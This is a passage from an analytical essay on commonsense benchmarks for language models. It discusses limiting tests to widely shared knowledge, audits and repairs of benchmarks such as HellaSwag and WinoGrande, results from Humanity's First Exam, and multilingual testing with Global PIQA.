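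Testers can also spend most of the money on the questions that divide people. Suppose they ask ten people each of 1,000 questions, and then ask another 90 people the 200 questions on which the first ten disagreed. They would need 28,000 answers and pay $4,200, instead of the 100,000 answers and $15,000 needed to ask 100 people every question. They would miss some contested questions, because when 80% of people agree on an answer, ten people will all give that answer about 11% of the time.

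## Testing only what nearly everyone accepts

A test maker can leave out questions that people disagree on, instead of paying many people to find out where they disagree. This is the main reply to the argument about answer keys. People everywhere share a large core of true beliefs, such as that dropped objects fall, so a test limited to that core can fairly have one gold label per question.

Such a test would leave out the questions about the falling wine glass, the thumbs-up, lighting after dark, and sugar and hyperactive children. It could instead ask whether it hurts to drop a hammer on your toe. Anyone would count a wrong answer to that question as the model's mistake rather than an annotation error.

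A right answer is less informative than a wrong one, because a model can correctly say that hammers hurt and still be wrong about what to bring to a wedding. A test limited to what nearly everyone accepts is a good way to detect a lack of common sense, but it can't establish that a model has the rest of it.

### Choosing the questions

Ernest Davis, Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern tried to write such questions for the Winograd Schema Challenge, which they published in 2012. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the reader must say what "it" is. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, list three requirements for these questions:

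- people can answer them easily;
- neither option has a statistical advantage, such as a closer association with the other words; and
- searching the web doesn't give away the answer.

Only the first requirement concerns agreement. The other two are there because a model can pick the answer everyone accepts without understanding the question.

Davis later surveyed 139 commonsense benchmarks and, as Chizhov and colleagues note, found widespread problems with the quality of their questions. He calls common sense only "largely sensible". Testing only the core leaves out the exceptions, which can still count as part of common sense.

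After auditing HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues drew up their own requirements for multiple-choice questions. The text should be grammatical, every option should make sense by itself, the options should have similar lengths, and the right one should fit the question clearly better than the others. The right answer should also depend on the question. When they gave the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 only the answer options from PIQA, it still chose the right one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the questions included, it scored 86%.

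### Humanity's First Exam

A team at Google has built a recent test around questions that are easy for people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, chose its 544 questions in four steps:

1. They wrote questions that each test one simple skill. They kept a question if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if it was easy to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a model to miss.
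2. They wrote several variations of each question, and again kept only those that some model had missed.
3. Four people answered each original question without a calculator, the web or AI. If fewer than three got it right, the whole set of variations was dropped.
4. They removed sets with ambiguous questions or wrong answers. This left 136 sets of four questions.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under their stricter standard, a model passed a set of four questions only if it answered all four correctly in each of four tries. The same five models passed 86% of the sets on average.

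| Model | Right on one try | Sets with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these questions but don't use it reliably. They base this on the models solving at least one question in nearly every set. This is a low standard, because a model can meet it without ever solving the other three questions in a set.

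The figures for the best model suggest a different explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to miss the same few questions every time. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it did much better. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right in all four, so it is rarely inconsistent, but it seems unable to answer about 2% of the questions. Weaker models are less consistent. GPT-6 Luna got 85% of the questions right at least once in four tries but only 61% right in all four.

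People might not meet the stricter standard either. On the original questions that stayed in the test, one person was right 90.8% of the time. Someone with that chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all four questions in a set right only 68% of the time, even with a single try at each. The 90.8% is probably also too high, because the same people's answers decided which questions stayed in. For example, if people solved every question 80% of the time, 82% of the questions would pass the three-out-of-four rule, and people would appear to score 87.5% on them. "Easy for people" here means only that most people usually get the answer.

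### Mistakes in seeing and mistakes in common sense

About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something points. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the errors by cause, and a second model came to nearly the same figure. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models.

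These failures would matter a good deal in a household robot, but a model that miscounts the steaming mugs in a picture may still have all the knowledge that people have about mugs.

A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, is closer to a failure of common sense. In these, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a different key condition. This is like concluding that Tweety flies after hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

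Little of the exam tests everyday knowledge. Of its 544 questions, only 16 are in the category for common sense and physical reasoning, 8 are on cause and effect, and 12 are on implied meaning. Together these make up less than 7% of the exam, and no category covers customs or social life. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Nearly anyone who can see and read the sign can answer, but the question tests a simple skill rather than what people already know about the world.

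The selection process helps explain the imbalance. Each question had to be easy for people but hard for at least one model in mid-2026, when models already answered most plain questions about everyday life correctly. The checks also removed every question from a trial category on the most likely outcome given some evidence, which is the kind of judgment needed to apply defaults. Kelly and colleagues set out to measure reliability on basic tasks, and their exam does that better than it would measure common sense.

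The exam handles popular errors better than a majority vote would. Its makers supplied the answers and used the four people's responses only to check whether each question was easy. In one case, three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. A majority vote would have made the treaty the gold label. The three-out-of-four rule removed the question instead, so repeating or avoiding the mistake couldn't affect a model's score.

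### Whether repairs make a benchmark more useful

Test makers can also move an existing benchmark closer to the shared core by removing or rewording the faulty questions that audits have found. The cleaner test should have higher criterion validity, meaning that its scores better predict a model's performance on an outside task that needs the same ability.

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans of the University of Antwerp measured it with 23 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They used four benchmarks and a repaired version of each:

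| Original | Repaired version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, a larger successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge | WinoWhat | Reworded the sentences |
| HellaSwag | GoldenSwag | Cut about 10,000 questions to 1,500 |
| Social IQa | Filtered Social IQa | Cut about 2,000 questions to 1,300 |
| PIQA | PIQA-RUP | Reworded the questions |

All the repaired versions except WinoWhat ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. None of the four was reliably better than its original at predicting performance on the outside tasks.

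The repairs are still useful because a corrected label stops a model from losing a point for a good answer, even if its rank stays the same. The models in this study also ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a few bad labels are unlikely to reverse the order of models that far apart. Bad labels matter more when two models are closely matched, as when removing flawed questions put o1 ahead of GPT-4 on Social IQa.

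WinoWhat was the exception, but the difference was in the wrong direction. One of the outside tasks tests whether a model can identify a character's false belief. The models' ranking on this task had a correlation of 0.883 with their ranking on WinoGrande but only 0.351 with their ranking on WinoWhat. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

The difference may come from how the repair worked. Each WinoGrande sentence has a blank and two options for filling it. The usual scoring method puts each option in the blank and compares the probabilities the model gives to the words that follow. Gevers and colleagues moved the blank to the end of the sentence so they could compare the probabilities of the options themselves, which they consider a more direct test. Every model they tried did worse overall. The largest LLaMA 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest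 OPT model from 60% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Many of the models scored within a few points of one another, so chance probably has a larger effect on their order on WinoWhat.

WinoGrande's high correlation may not be due to common sense either. Larger and better-trained models tend to do well on most tests, and scores on mathematics and logic questions from MMLU-Redux also predicted the false-belief results. The researchers therefore adjusted for each model's size, family, and scores on three tests of other abilities. After that, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and an outside task was statistically significant.

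That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 23 models and at least seven quantities to adjust for, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant in a single test, and higher if researchers run many tests. Commonsense scores may add some information that general ability doesn't, but this sample is too small to show it with this method.

A second method gave more positive results. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores, first without the commonsense scores and then with them. They predicted both accuracy and macro-F1, a measure that gives each possible label equal weight. They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones.

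| Outside task | What the model must work out | Predictions that used commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character believes | Good (*R*² = 0.48 for accuracy) |
| TRIP | Which story fits a series of physical changes | Good (0.45) |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | Fair (0.24) |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | Above zero (accuracy only) |
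| Implicature | What a speaker suggests without saying it | Above zero on macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | Above zero on macro-F1 only |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | Below zero |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | Below zero |

Adding the commonsense scores raised *R*² by 0.77 for False Beliefs and by 0.41 for TRIP. Without them, the predictions for False Beliefs were worse than using the average. The benchmarks therefore give some useful information about new models, but only for some tasks. Because there were only six families, the researchers treat even these results as descriptive.

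A benchmark's subject was also a poor guide to which tasks it predicted. Overall, pairs of benchmarks and tasks from the same area, such as Social IQa and the false-belief task, were less closely related than pairs from different areas.

The benchmarks offer limited help in choosing a model for one of these tasks. Among 23 models ranked by accuracy, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference would be about 7.7 places.

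The study has other limits. Its models all date from 2022 to 2024, and none is as capable as today's leading systems. Some of the outside tasks are very short. CEI, for example, has only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and no benchmark could predict such a noisy result well. The tasks are also multiple-choice tests with gold labels, so the study doesn't measure how well benchmark scores predict whether a model is useful to people in daily life.

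### Whether agreement in one place holds elsewhere

The reply works only if test makers can recognise which questions belong to the shared core. Four or five people are too few to establish that nearly everyone accepts an answer. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of a population agrees on an answer, a test maker needs about 59 people chosen at random from that population, all giving the same answer. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether any other population agrees, and Kelly and colleagues don't describe the backgrounds of the people who checked their exam.

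*Global PIQA* (2025) comes closer to testing the assumption. Two English speakers wrote 109 questions about objects, space, time and counting, meant to work in any culture. Native speakers then checked the translations in 131 languages and dialects, and whether each question still made sense and had the right answer. All but six of the questions passed.

The failures were partly due to language. In at least 25 of the languages and dialects, the same verb means both "melt" and "dissolve", which spoiled a question about sugar. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east or west, so two more questions had to be dropped from the Ekpeye version.

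A survival rate of 103 out of 109 supports the claim that a shared core exists, but it probably overstates how easily people would agree. The checkers could see the intended answer, and accepting a reasonable answer is easier than coming up with it. They were mostly researchers, and some languages had only one checker. A stronger test would give ordinary people in many countries the questions without the answers and count how often they agree.

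Even when a test covers only shared knowledge, it may not measure the same thing in every language. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the study, averaged 88% on these questions in European languages but only 61% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. The best score by any model in Ekpeye was 33%, and guessing would give 25%. The questions were the same, so the models presumably struggled mainly with the languages rather than with the facts about objects. A low score in Ekpeye is still a problem for its speakers, but it is weak evidence that a model doesn't know how sugar behaves in water.

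### What the agreement rule removes

A test that requires more agreement about its statements can cover less of ordinary life. Requiring unanimity would have left only 6.6% of the statements in Whiting and Watts's survey. Cleaning up a test can also narrow it. Chizhov and colleagues warn that applying their checks to HellaSwag would remove most of the scenes from video captions and leave mainly how-to instructions.

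A test limited to what nearly everyone accepts can still include some social questions. People in most places would probably agree that a small child lost in a crowd is frightened, or that someone who has just been insulted is more likely to be angry than grateful. A test maker who wants a broad test can look for questions like these, instead of asking mostly about falling objects because agreement is easier to find there. But much of what people need to know about one another varies from place to place, including how to greet an older relative and when a joke is rude.

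Leaving out local knowledge can change which model looks better. Suppose model A gets 99% of shared questions and 60% of local ones right, while model B gets 97% and 85%. A test with only shared questions would rank A first. But if a fifth of a user's questions depend on local knowledge, A will get about 91% of them all right and B about 95%.

*Global PIQA* avoids this by keeping two sets of questions and reporting them separately. For the second set, native speakers wrote their own questions in 136 languages and dialects, and about 60% of the questions involve local foods, customs or similar matters. That figure doesn't measure how much of common sense is local, because the organisers encouraged such questions and prioritised them when choosing the final set.

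Separate scores for shared and local questions can reveal gaps that the shared score alone would hide. In Lingala, a language spoken in the two Congos, the best score was 92% on the shared questions and 72% on the local ones. Guessing would score higher on the local questions because they have two options instead of four. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the size of the gap is uncertain.
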